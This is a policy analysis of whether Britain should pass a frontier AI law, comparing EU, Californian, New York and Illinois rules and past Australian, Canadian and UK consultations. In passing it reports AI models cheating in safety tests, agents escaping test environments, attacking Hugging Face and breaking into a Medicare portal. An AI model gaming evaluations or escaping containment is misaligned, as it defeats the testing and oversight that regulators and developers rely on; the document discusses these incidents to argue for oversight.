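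Much of this follows from ministers' choice of a network security bill. They could add a power over AI cyber incidents to it within weeks, without finding parliamentary time for an AI bill, but they could hardly have added general duties on frontier developers. In December the business secretary also ruled out a frontier AI law, so the clause was not a first step towards one.

MPs still have to agree to the clause before Royal Assent because it came from the Lords. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the government reintroduced the bill in the Commons on 14 May 2026, and the Lords version followed on 17 June. Regulations under the clause may also take time, since ministers do not expect to lay any under the chatbot power until 2027. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical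 infrastructure within two years. At the pace of the chatbot rules, the first regulations on AI incidents would take more than half of those two years.

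## What a frontier AI law would contain, and the case for and against it

The clause in the cyber bill would reach a model developer only through its customers. On 18 November 2026, a month after the government tabled the clause, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had a Labour majority, described what a law aimed directly at developers would have to cover. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety.

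The committee had started taking evidence on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. MPs put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from AISI and senior officials. In the November report, the MPs called AISI's work invaluable but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

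Each gap corresponds to a duty or power that Parliament could create.

| Gap the committee identified | What a law could do about it |
|---|---|
| I. No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Set limits that apply to every developer |
| II. No statutory power of access to models | Require developers to let official testers in before release |
| III. No independent verification of safety claims | Have auditors or officials check the developer's evidence |
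| IV. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Start the duties before release, with security standards for the company's own use |
| V. No proof of safety before release | Make the developer submit evidence first |
| VI. No compulsory incident reports | Set a deadline and name a body to receive them |
| VII. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Let a regulator suspend a model, subject to appeal |
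| VIII. Too few safeguards for irreversible release | Apply stricter tests before a developer publishes a model's weights |
| IX. Inadequate liability and redress | Make developers answer for faults that only they can fix |
| X. Too little protection for whistleblowers | Protect staff who report dangers, even where no one has broken a law |

The committee also suggested that one statute would not be enough. It described five approaches that may be needed together: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal offences for people who misuse models, and an international convention.

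The flexible regulator that Ritchie and colleagues proposed in 2025 would be narrower, overseeing only the most advanced AI development. It would also work from broad principles. For example, it might require a developer to reduce the risk of serious cyberattacks as far as is reasonably practicable, and leave the developer to show how, rather than order it to run a named test and score below a set figure. British employers have had a similar duty to do what is reasonably practicable since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

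The two proposals fit together fairly well. The committee's general duty to prevent harm is itself a broad principle, and a regulator would need most of the powers on the list to enforce it. The regulator could not judge a developer's precautions without access to the model or reports of what had gone wrong.

### What other legislatures have already passed

Most of these duties are already law somewhere. The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, separate from its risk tiers for particular uses, and three American states have passed frontier AI laws.

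| Law | When it applies | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of models presumed to be high-risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft, report serious incidents | The Commission can demand access, restrict or recall a model, and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
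| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
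| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | State enforcement, supported by the audits |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the terms of the New York law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first in any American state.

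California's law resembles Peter Kyle's abandoned plan to make voluntary agreements binding. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can penalise them for breaking it. Companies agreed to publish a similar framework under the Seoul commitments, but nobody was given the power to enforce it. California still lets each company choose its own limits, so its law does more to address the lack of verification than the lack of a standard for acceptable risk.

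Britain has set such limits for other industries. The Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as about the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. No AI regulator could calculate a comparable figure for a model today, because there is no long record of failures to work from. California's law instead defines the harms it covers, roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Parliament could easily copy this definition, but deciding how unlikely such an incident must be before a company may release a model is much harder. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that government, answerable to Parliament, should ultimately make that decision.

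The financial penalties differ far more than the duties. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The American laws therefore depend heavily on publicity and on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the state.

### Deciding which developers to cover

A frontier AI law needs a test for who is covered, and most existing ones start with training compute. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

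training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer does about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve the prediction.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

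6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's. The model would therefore have extra duties in the EU but none under California's frontier law. If trained on the same data, it would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross California's threshold.

The total number of parameters can also be misleading, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same data, which is below both thresholds.

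#### Compute spent after initial training

The formula covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now use a great deal of compute afterwards, for example on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. Lawmakers can count these later stages too. California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the preamble to the EU's Act includes work to improve a model before deployment. The example model would cross California's threshold if its developer used another 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it after pretraining.

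Compute used while the model is answering a question is harder to include. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, and they often do better when they have longer. Producing one token takes about two calculations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the example model. A 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A 100,000-token answer takes a hundred times as much, but that is still only about one 450-millionth of the compute used in training. A developer or customer can therefore get better results from a model with little extra compute, without moving it any closer to a training threshold.

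Caputo saw this as a threat to almost every frontier AI law then in force or in draft. He argued that pretraining might be reaching its limits, partly because good training data is scarce, though he acknowledged that researchers disagreed. The legal problem exists either way, because two models with the same training compute may pose very different risks once reasoning adds substantially to what a model can do. He also expected more companies to reach the frontier by different routes, which would make it harder for a regulator to rely on watching a few familiar companies.

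The EU's Act already lets the Commission classify a model below the compute threshold, either on the basis of the model's capabilities or by the Commission's own decision. Caputo still expected the threshold to matter most in practice, because it is the only clear cut-off and the AI Office cannot test every model on the market. He recommended more transparency, closer monitoring of inputs such as data and the compute used to run models, and more expertise inside regulators.

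#### Covering companies as well as models

It would probably be better to base most duties on the developer rather than on individual models. One company may have dozens of models at various stages of development, and some of the greatest risks come from models it has not released. California partly follows this approach by reserving its heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. But a well-funded newcomer could train a very capable model before it had many customers. A threshold based on yearly spending on AI research and computing would cover that company sooner.

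Parliament could combine these tests. A compute threshold would determine when developers must notify the regulator, spending would determine which companies have the main duties, and the regulator could add a company whose models turned out to be unusually capable. The regulator would have to publish its reasons and allow an appeal, since it could otherwise extend the law well beyond the handful of companies that Labour described in 2024.

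None of this would catch every dangerous system. A specialised tool for designing proteins or viruses may need far less compute than a chatbot. Ritchie and colleagues propose separate defensive measures against such tools, which seems wiser than lowering the threshold until it covers hundreds of harmless models.

### Testing and evidence before release

Three of the gaps the committee identified concern the period before a model's public release. A power of access would let AISI or a regulator test the model. Independent verification would let an outside party check the developer's claims about it. A duty to produce evidence would require the developer to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable.

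The biggest change would be in who has to produce evidence, because developers would have to make their case first instead of leaving officials to find the danger. Britain has required something similar for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster. An operator must submit a safety case, a structured argument that it has identified and controlled the major hazards, and cannot operate the platform until the regulator accepts it.

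The comparison has limits because engineers know a good deal about how fires spread on a platform, while the government doubted in 2024 that any technique could justify declaring an AI system safe. Models have also cheated in AISI's tests since then. A regulator could still reject a poor argument, such as one that relied on tests the model had probably seen in training. But neither the regulator nor the public should treat an accepted safety case as proof that the model is safe.

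No existing frontier law goes as far as the offshore rules. The EU's Act requires developers to evaluate their models and keep documentation for the AI Office, which can demand access and run its own tests. Developers don't need approval before release, however. California requires a report when a company releases a new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Illinois will also require yearly audits, but an audit may come months after a model is released.

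Independent checking matters because developers decide how much of the evidence other people see. When Byrne questioned Andy Burnham, the prime minister, in a Commons committee on 30 November, he complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript published in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some redactions are reasonable, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help people defeat it. A statutory auditor could read the full version in confidence and tell the public whether the published summary was fair.

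Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies. They would see problems earlier than an auditor who visits once a year, and could watch how staff use unreleased models. But over time they might grow close to the people they were supposed to check. Moving them regularly between companies would help, and they would need a clear right to report to someone outside the company.

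### Dangers inside the company

Rules that apply only once a model is released don't cover models that developers use only internally. This gap became more important in late 2026 because AI companies were using their models to build the next ones. Burnham read MPs part of a letter from AISI warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI said it remained highly uncertain about this, but it also reported evidence that the use of AI was already speeding up development.

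A law could require a developer to tell the regulator about its largest training runs, keep records of what its agents do, and meet a minimum standard of containment, meaning the barriers that stop a model from reaching other systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test, and AISI's testing put outsiders at risk the same month. A containment rule would therefore have to cover testing by companies and government as well as products.

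California requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This gives officials some information but no power to make a company change anything. The EU's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so they give the Commission less power over unreleased models.

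#### Incident reports and whistleblowers

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, but the definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. California's definition mostly covers death, injury or a clear increase in catastrophic risk, and the EU's also concentrates on serious harm, such as deaths or disruption to critical infrastructure. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not clearly qualify under either. A British law could do better by requiring a report whenever a model gets past a control meant to contain it, even if staff stop it before it does any damage. Other developers could then check for the same fault.

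A company may miss an incident or decide that it falls just outside the definition, so staff need a safe way to report it themselves. British employment law already protects workers who disclose a danger to health and safety or a breach of a legal duty. Workers can use this protection most easily when they tell their employer or an official body listed for that subject, but there is no frontier AI regulator to list. If a company trains a dangerous model without breaking any law, an employee has no breach to report and must argue instead that the danger is serious enough to qualify for protection.

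California protects whistleblowers whose work involves managing catastrophic risks, and large developers there must give them an anonymous way to report concerns. An engineer on another team might see the same problem but have less protection, so a British law ought to cover everyone, including contractors. It would help staff in London more than those in San Francisco, but several of the largest developers employ people in Britain who know what is happening elsewhere in the company.

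### Stopping a release, and releases that nobody can reverse

A power to halt a model is the most serious part of a frontier AI law and needs the most careful limits. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The three states rely on publication, reports and penalties, and give officials no comparable general power over releases.

A British regulator would probably need the power to order both short suspensions and longer bans. A suspension of perhaps a few weeks would allow time to investigate a serious warning, while a longer ban would require stronger evidence and a full right of appeal. Under the Online Safety Act, even an interim court order takes almost as much evidence as a final one, as Ofcom's experience with X shows. If a regulator had to prove its whole case before suspending a model, it could act only after much of the harm had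 happened.

Timing matters even more for open-weight models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The sensible test before publication therefore measures what the model can do after someone has tried to remove them, because its behaviour with the safeguards intact is a poor guide to how criminals will use it.

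British law alone cannot control the spread of open-weight models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that Chinese developers increasingly release such models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control. Parliament could stop a London company from publishing weights, but a similar model might appear in China a few months later. The delay would still have some value if hospitals and banks used it to repair their systems. Britain could also restrict the use of a particular open model in essential services, which would be easier to enforce than a ban on downloading it.

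### Who pays and who enforces

When an AI product causes harm, the firm that uses it may be liable for a fault that only the developer can correct. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the firms that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful and worse placed to find the risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

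Parliament could make contract terms unenforceable if they let a developer escape responsibility for defects in the model itself. It could also let an injured person sue the developer directly. The EU is extending its product liability rules to software in December 2026, so that people can claim for some injuries and damage without proving negligence. Those rules do not cover ordinary discrimination, so they would not help an applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool.

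Liability also works badly for the largest risks. A developer whose model contributed to a disaster might not have enough money to compensate everyone, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that thinks the disaster will never happen. Clearer liability rules are still worth having for everyday harms, but they can't replace precautions before release.

#### Whether AISI should become the regulator

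AISI already knows the models, so it is the obvious candidate to enforce the law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is cautious about this, and wants to protect and strengthen both voluntary cooperation and AISI's access to talent. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

Aviation offers a reasonable model. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed but does not assign blame or punish anyone. The Civil Aviation Authority, a separate body, makes sure airlines follow the rules. AISI could likewise remain the place where developers and officials discuss problems openly, while a small regulator issued orders and penalties. The law would have to state when AISI must pass on what it learns to the regulator. Without any of that information, the regulator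 would know too little to do its job, but companies would treat AISI as the regulator if it passed on everything.

Two bodies would cost more than one and compete for the same few specialists. The regulator that Ritchie and colleagues propose would need particularly able staff, because broad principles leave many decisions to officials. A weak regulator with broad principles might accept whatever the companies told it.

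### Reynolds, Byrne and access to models

By late 2026 ministers had moved from arguing that existing regulators were enough to arguing that a law would backfire. In a September letter to Byrne, the AI minister had said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November Burnham set out four principles: human control of AI, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. Byrne replied that they echoed much of his committee's report.

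Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected turning such principles into a British statute. Constantin reports that he told the BBC a law could mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models", and that no country could pass one on its own. He also thought legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that the problem was "not as easy" as passing a law. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

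Reynolds was right that access is valuable to ordinary businesses as well as to cyber defenders. A developer would also lose less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU, which has more than six times as many people. So the fact that companies still sell in the EU under its AI Act doesn't prove that they would accept equally demanding British rules.

But his argument depends on what the law contains. Large developers already have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents in California, and will soon have to do so in New York and Illinois. If Britain required the same documents and copies of the same reports, the extra work would be small, and a company seems unlikely to give up a profitable market to avoid it. A long compulsory test before every release would give companies more reason to leave, particularly if a British regulator took several weeks over a model that American customers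 could already use.

Burnham's evidence also weakens the idea that developers would resist any law. He told MPs that he had spoken to leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed because the guardrails were missing. They may still not welcome a British regulator, since companies often prefer common international rules to separate national ones, and may ask for regulation in general while opposing each bill.

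#### What the figures on delayed releases show

The best available figures, which Smith cites, come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Ritchie and Anderljung worked when they proposed a frontier regulator. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the United Kingdom and 11% in the EU.

The comparison is too rough to show how much of the gap of four percentage points is due to the AI Act. European data protection and competition law can also delay products, and Britain has its own versions of both. Some companies may plan a single launch for the whole of Europe, so that EU rules delay British releases too, in which case the gap would understate the effect of those rules. The Commission also could not fine developers under the general-purpose rules until August 2026, two months before Smith's article, so the figures are weak evidence of how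 companies behave once they can be fined.

The percentages also count delayed releases together with releases that never happened. A week's wait for a new image generator matters much less than six months without a model that finds security flaws. The study gives a good reason to monitor access closely and avoid slow procedures, but it does not support the claim that a modest law would make Britain lose access to frontier AI.

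#### The fear for AISI's early access

Constantin, citing a Guardian report, writes that officials worry AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. AISI had just found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours, and the government would lose such warnings if companies stopped cooperating.

A statute could guarantee access to models sold in Britain, but it could less easily guarantee access to models months before launch or to those offered only in the United States, such as Mythos 5.1. Britain might therefore gain certainty about ordinary releases but lose some of the informal access from which it learns most about what is coming. Ministers could reduce this risk by keeping AISI separate from the regulator and limiting how officials use what AISI learns in confidence. They could also begin with incident reports and whistleblower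 protection, which do not require AISI to compel anyone. The officials' fear is a good reason to choose carefully which duties to introduce first, but a weaker reason to have none.

### How far a British law can reach

Reynolds also argued that a country with AI rules but no developers to apply them to is no better off than one with developers and no rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee partly supports him, acknowledging that firms based in the United States and China build most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. But Britain does have a developer to regulate in Google DeepMind, which began in London and still has its headquarters there, although its parent company is American.

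For other developers, the reach of the law would depend on what they do in Britain:

- **A company sells access to its model in Britain.** Parliament can make testing, evidence and incident reports a condition of sale, as it already does for foreign medicines and cars.
- **A company keeps a model inside an American laboratory.** Britain can ask for information as a condition of selling its other models, but could hardly enforce an order to stop training.
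- **A foreign developer publishes open weights and has no British business.** A fine would be difficult to collect, so Britain would have to regulate the firms that host or use the model.
- **An agent running abroad attacks a British network.** A law on developers might make this less likely if they change their practices worldwide, but better cyber defences would matter more.

Byrne's reply to Reynolds therefore works for sales but much less well for internal use, which worried AISI most in its November letter. This is a serious limit, but it isn't unique to AI. Britain regulates foreign banks and drug companies that operate there without controlling everything they do at home. International rules would better address the dangers that sales conditions can't, and the committee has asked for evidence on a global convention during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A domestic law could help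 by teaching officials which duties work. It could also provoke Washington, which has already shown that it can restrict British access.

### The risk of making rules too early

British governments have called specific AI rules premature since 2018, and compute thresholds show that this view had some merit. Caputo's warning about reasoning models came within about a year of the EU settling on its threshold. He also thought the Act's use of the word "model" was becoming a problem, because much of the risk was moving to systems and agents built around models. A detailed British law passed in 2023 would probably have become outdated in similar ways.

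The main attraction of a principles-based regulator is that Parliament could require developers to control serious risks, and the regulator could change its guidance as testing improved. The disadvantage is that companies would not know exactly how much they had to do until the regulator had decided some cases. If the law covered only a few developers, each could at least discuss its plans with the regulator directly, which would be impossible with thousands of businesses.

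Parliament can also give different duties different starting dates. Illinois's law will take effect in 2027 but will not require audits until 2028, which gives auditors time to develop their methods. Britain could start with incident reports and whistleblower protection, add access for testing once AISI and the regulator have agreed on procedures, and leave compulsory safety cases until there is better evidence that they work. Ministers would need a deadline for each stage, or they could put off the harder parts indefinitely without repealing them.

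AISI is uncertain how quickly AI will advance, which counts against rules that depend on detailed predictions and in favour of rules that give officials information early. A government that waits until it is certain that AI systems are building better AI systems may find out only after the process is well under way.

### Whether regulation would increase trust

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that Britain will miss much of the economic growth AI could bring if people do not trust the technology. The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to yearly growth in British labour productivity over ten years, and translates the higher figure into up to £38 billion of extra output a year. It argues that trust has already been damaged by recent incidents in which agents escaped from test environments and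 entered government systems.

The argument is plausible, but the numbers measure what AI might contribute, not how much of that depends on a frontier AI law. A business may avoid AI because the software is unreliable or expensive, or its staff lack the skills to use it. Compulsory testing of a few advanced models would not address any of these problems.

Trust in everyday AI probably depends more on what happens after a mistake. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and about people who did not know that AI was affecting them. A worker in that position needs to find out what happened and get the decision corrected. Better liability and redress would help her do that, while an incident report about a frontier model would probably do little for her.

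Another of the committee's economic arguments, which applies more directly to a frontier law, is that Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of testing systems and checking developers' claims about them. Compulsory audits would create customers for British specialists, and AISI's reputation would help them win work abroad. But if British standards differed too much from those in California or Brussels, companies would have to pay for separate audits, and British firms would struggle more to win foreign work.

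## Other consultations compared: Australia, Canada, and UK online harms and copyright

Australia and Canada proposed wide-ranging AI laws and later dropped them, although Australia has since promised a narrower one. In the UK, a white paper on online harms led to an Act four and a half years later, and a consultation on copyright led ministers to stop supporting a change that would have favoured AI developers.

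### Australia's ten guardrails

From 1 June to 4 August 2023, the Australian Government asked whether the country had the right arrangements for governing AI. It received more than 500 submissions, and over 500 people attended online town halls or roundtables, according to the *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation* (Australian Government, Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The largest group of submissions, about a fifth, came from people writing in a personal capacity.

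Ministers replied in January 2024 that respondents broadly agreed voluntary commitments were not enough to prevent harm. In September they published firm proposals in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). Organisations that develop or use high-risk AI would have to follow ten mandatory "guardrails":

1. Publish an accountability process that makes clear who is responsible for what.
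2. Identify risks and reduce them.
3. Secure the system, and check the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the system before release and monitor it afterwards.
5. Make sure that a person can oversee it and step in.
6. Tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates what they see.
7. Give people a way to challenge the results.
8. Share information about risks with other firms in the supply chain.
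9. Keep records that outsiders can check.
10. Complete a conformity assessment before release, and repeat it periodically.

Much of this came from the EU's AI Act and a Canadian bill. The department preferred to define high risk by principles, such as the effect on a person's rights, health or legal position, but asked whether a fixed list of uses would work better. Under the principles, a service that scans CVs and judges applicants would count as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

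The guardrails would also have applied to every general-purpose model, because nobody can foresee all the ways people will use one. The department set no compute threshold, so developers of small models would have had the same duties as developers of frontier models. Officials apparently saw this as a problem, since they asked whether low-risk models should have different guardrails. Companies training the most powerful models would also have had to tell the government about their training runs.

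Respondents could choose between three legal routes.

| Route | Where the duties would be | Who would enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | In existing laws, amended one by one | Existing regulators |
| Framework | In one new Act, with matching changes to existing laws | Existing regulators |
| Whole economy | In a new Australian AI Act | Whoever the Act appointed |

The department compared the first route to the approach of Rishi Sunak's government in Britain. The second route is close to the short statute that some British peers have wanted, but would put duties on companies as well as regulators.

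The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis report in *Taking responsibility* (2024) that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October.

The department also cited Britain's promised AI bill and the Canadian bill as signs that other countries were moving towards binding rules. The Canadian bill lapsed four months later, and the British government never published its own.

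#### The Productivity Commission's objection

The most influential objection came ten months after the consultation closed. The Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the Australian government on economic policy, released its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), on 5 August 2025. The commission wanted governments to rely on existing laws and to introduce technology-specific rules only "as a last resort" (quoted in Capital Brief, *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*). It recommended putting the guardrails on hold until a review had established whether AI needed rules of its own (Dawson, 2025).

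The department had already described one large gap in 2024: many Australian laws put duties on businesses that use AI but not on those that develop it. A further review was unlikely to change that finding, though it could have shown which laws to amend. Looking for gaps before filling them is still sensible, and British MPs had asked their own government for a similar review.

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that the plan kept existing laws as the foundation and dropped the mandatory guardrails. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, describes this as giving business what it wanted. The Productivity Commission's final report, which Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies* dates to 19 December,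 repeated the "last resort" advice that ministers had already taken.

The plan did include a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. In *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's section on risk, the department asked regulators to report gaps in the law to the institute and promised that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) reports that ministers also scrapped a proposed advisory body of AI experts. Australia's position at the end of 2025 was therefore very close to Britain's.

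#### The return to binding rules in 2026

Australia's position soon changed. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, created an Office of AI in his department and signalled that companies would have to meet conditions to enter the Australian market, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. In September the government consulted again, through the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026), on requirements for large data centres and for companies that train AI in Australia. The safety conditions for frontier training included incident reporting.

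The same month, OpenAI told the government that one of its models had broken into a Medicare statistics portal in June. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the company sent the warning to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day. Ministers considered the damage minor but the delay unacceptable, and commissioned a review.

On 10 November Albanese announced a frontier AI law and a regulator to enforce it. Companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that they would have to assess risks and publish safety frameworks.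 The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

The Medicare incident probably explains the emphasis on reporting, but not the whole change of policy, because Albanese had promised conditions on market access two months before he learned of the breach.

The announcement is also awkward for the British argument that no country can legislate alone. Albanese called Australia a "first mover" and promised the independent evaluation that Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, rejected weeks later. Australia has no law in force, so it has not yet tested Reynolds's fear of losing access to models. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) gives no date for the legislation. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*,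 writes that the government intends to legislate its national AI standards in early 2027, though these also cover data centres and may not include all the new duties.

The frontier law would bring back only part of the 2024 plan, covering the testing and security of advanced models but not a small company's recruitment software. For everyday AI, the nearest new rule is a privacy duty that starts on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by privacy law must then state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Neely notes that this duty applies even if a person reviews the result, whereas Britain's safeguards on automated decisions do not apply if the review is meaningful. But the disclosure gives a rejected applicant much less than the seventh guardrail, which would have created a right to challenge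 the decision.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada did most of its consulting after it had written its bill. In June 2022 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) without having held a public consultation on it. AIDA was one part of Bill C-27, which was mainly about privacy.

AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, publish descriptions of them and report serious harm. The heaviest fines could reach C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. But the bill left ministers to define "high-impact" later by regulation, which the government expected to take about two years after the bill passed. Members of Parliament were therefore debating the penalties without knowing which companies might face them.

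Critics also objected that the proposed regulator, an AI and Data Commissioner, would work inside Champagne's department, whose job included promoting the Canadian AI industry. The commissioner might have had to choose between enforcing the law and supporting the minister's economic policy.

Champagne told MPs in 2023 that the government had held more than 300 meetings about the bill since introducing it. Most were with businesses. That November he sent the committee examining the bill a long set of amendments that answered some of the criticism. The amendments listed the classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose models. The Australian department studied the amendments closely and noted that they would apply to all general-purpose models. Developers would have had to assess foreseeable harms, test whether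 their precautions worked, and allow for human oversight.

The amendments made AIDA clearer, but the committee now had to examine what was in many respects a new law, attached to an already controversial privacy bill. MPs were still working through Bill C-27 clause by clause when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session, and unfinished government bills normally lapse with it, so AIDA lapsed without being defeated in a vote.

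Mark Carney's government won the election that April and did not revive the bill. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he wanted to put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. Unlike Champagne, he consulted before acting, but for only 30 days. In October 2025 the government collected views on a new national AI strategy, while a task force gathered advice from its members' own networks. More than 11,300 people took part.

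The department used several language models to help sort the answers, and published a summary in February 2026. Many respondents wanted enforceable rules. Civil liberties groups and academics complained that a month was too short and that the task force leaned towards industry, and some of them organised their own "People's Consultation". Solomon had delayed the strategy from the end of 2025 to 2026.

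In 2022 the government had a detailed legal text, but the public had no chance to influence it before it reached Parliament. Anyone could comment in the 2025 exercise, which covered a strategy and gave people no draft law to respond to.

### The Online Harms White Paper

British ministers published the Online Harms White Paper in April 2019. They proposed giving social networks and similar services a legal duty of care towards their users, enforced by an independent regulator. The duty would cover illegal material, such as images of child abuse, and some legal material that could do serious harm, such as posts encouraging self-harm.

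The consultation ran for twelve weeks and drew more than 2,400 responses. Children's charities generally wanted strong rules. Free speech groups and many individuals feared that companies would delete lawful posts to avoid fines.

In their initial response, in February 2020, ministers said they were inclined to appoint Ofcom as the regulator, and promised not to make companies remove particular kinds of legal content seen by adults. Companies would instead have to state what they allowed and apply their own rules consistently. The full response followed in December 2020, and a draft bill in May 2021.

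#### What kept the bill alive

The proposal survived three changes of prime minister, a general election and the pandemic, partly because of public pressure, much of it from bereaved parents. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm online, and her father became one of the best-known campaigners for the law. In September 2022, a coroner found that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". The government had paused the bill that summer during a Conservative leadership contest, and the finding made the bill much harder to abandon.

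The Conservatives had also promised legislation in their 2019 manifesto, and Labour wanted a law, so ministers faced more pressure to strengthen the bill than to drop it. Ofcom was already preparing to act as the regulator. Because the government had published a draft, a joint committee of MPs and peers could spend months examining it and recommending changes. Anyone who wanted ministers to keep their promise could point to particular clauses, which nobody could do with the frontier AI bill promised in 2024.

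The government introduced the final version in March 2022 and carried it over into the next session of Parliament, so, unlike AIDA, it did not lapse. It became the Online Safety Act in October 2023.

#### How the proposal changed

The Act is weaker than the white paper on content that is legal but harmful to adults. Ministers removed the duties covering this content in November 2022, after critics, including several leading Conservatives, argued that they would encourage censorship. Large platforms must instead give adults tools to avoid some of this content and apply their own terms of service consistently.

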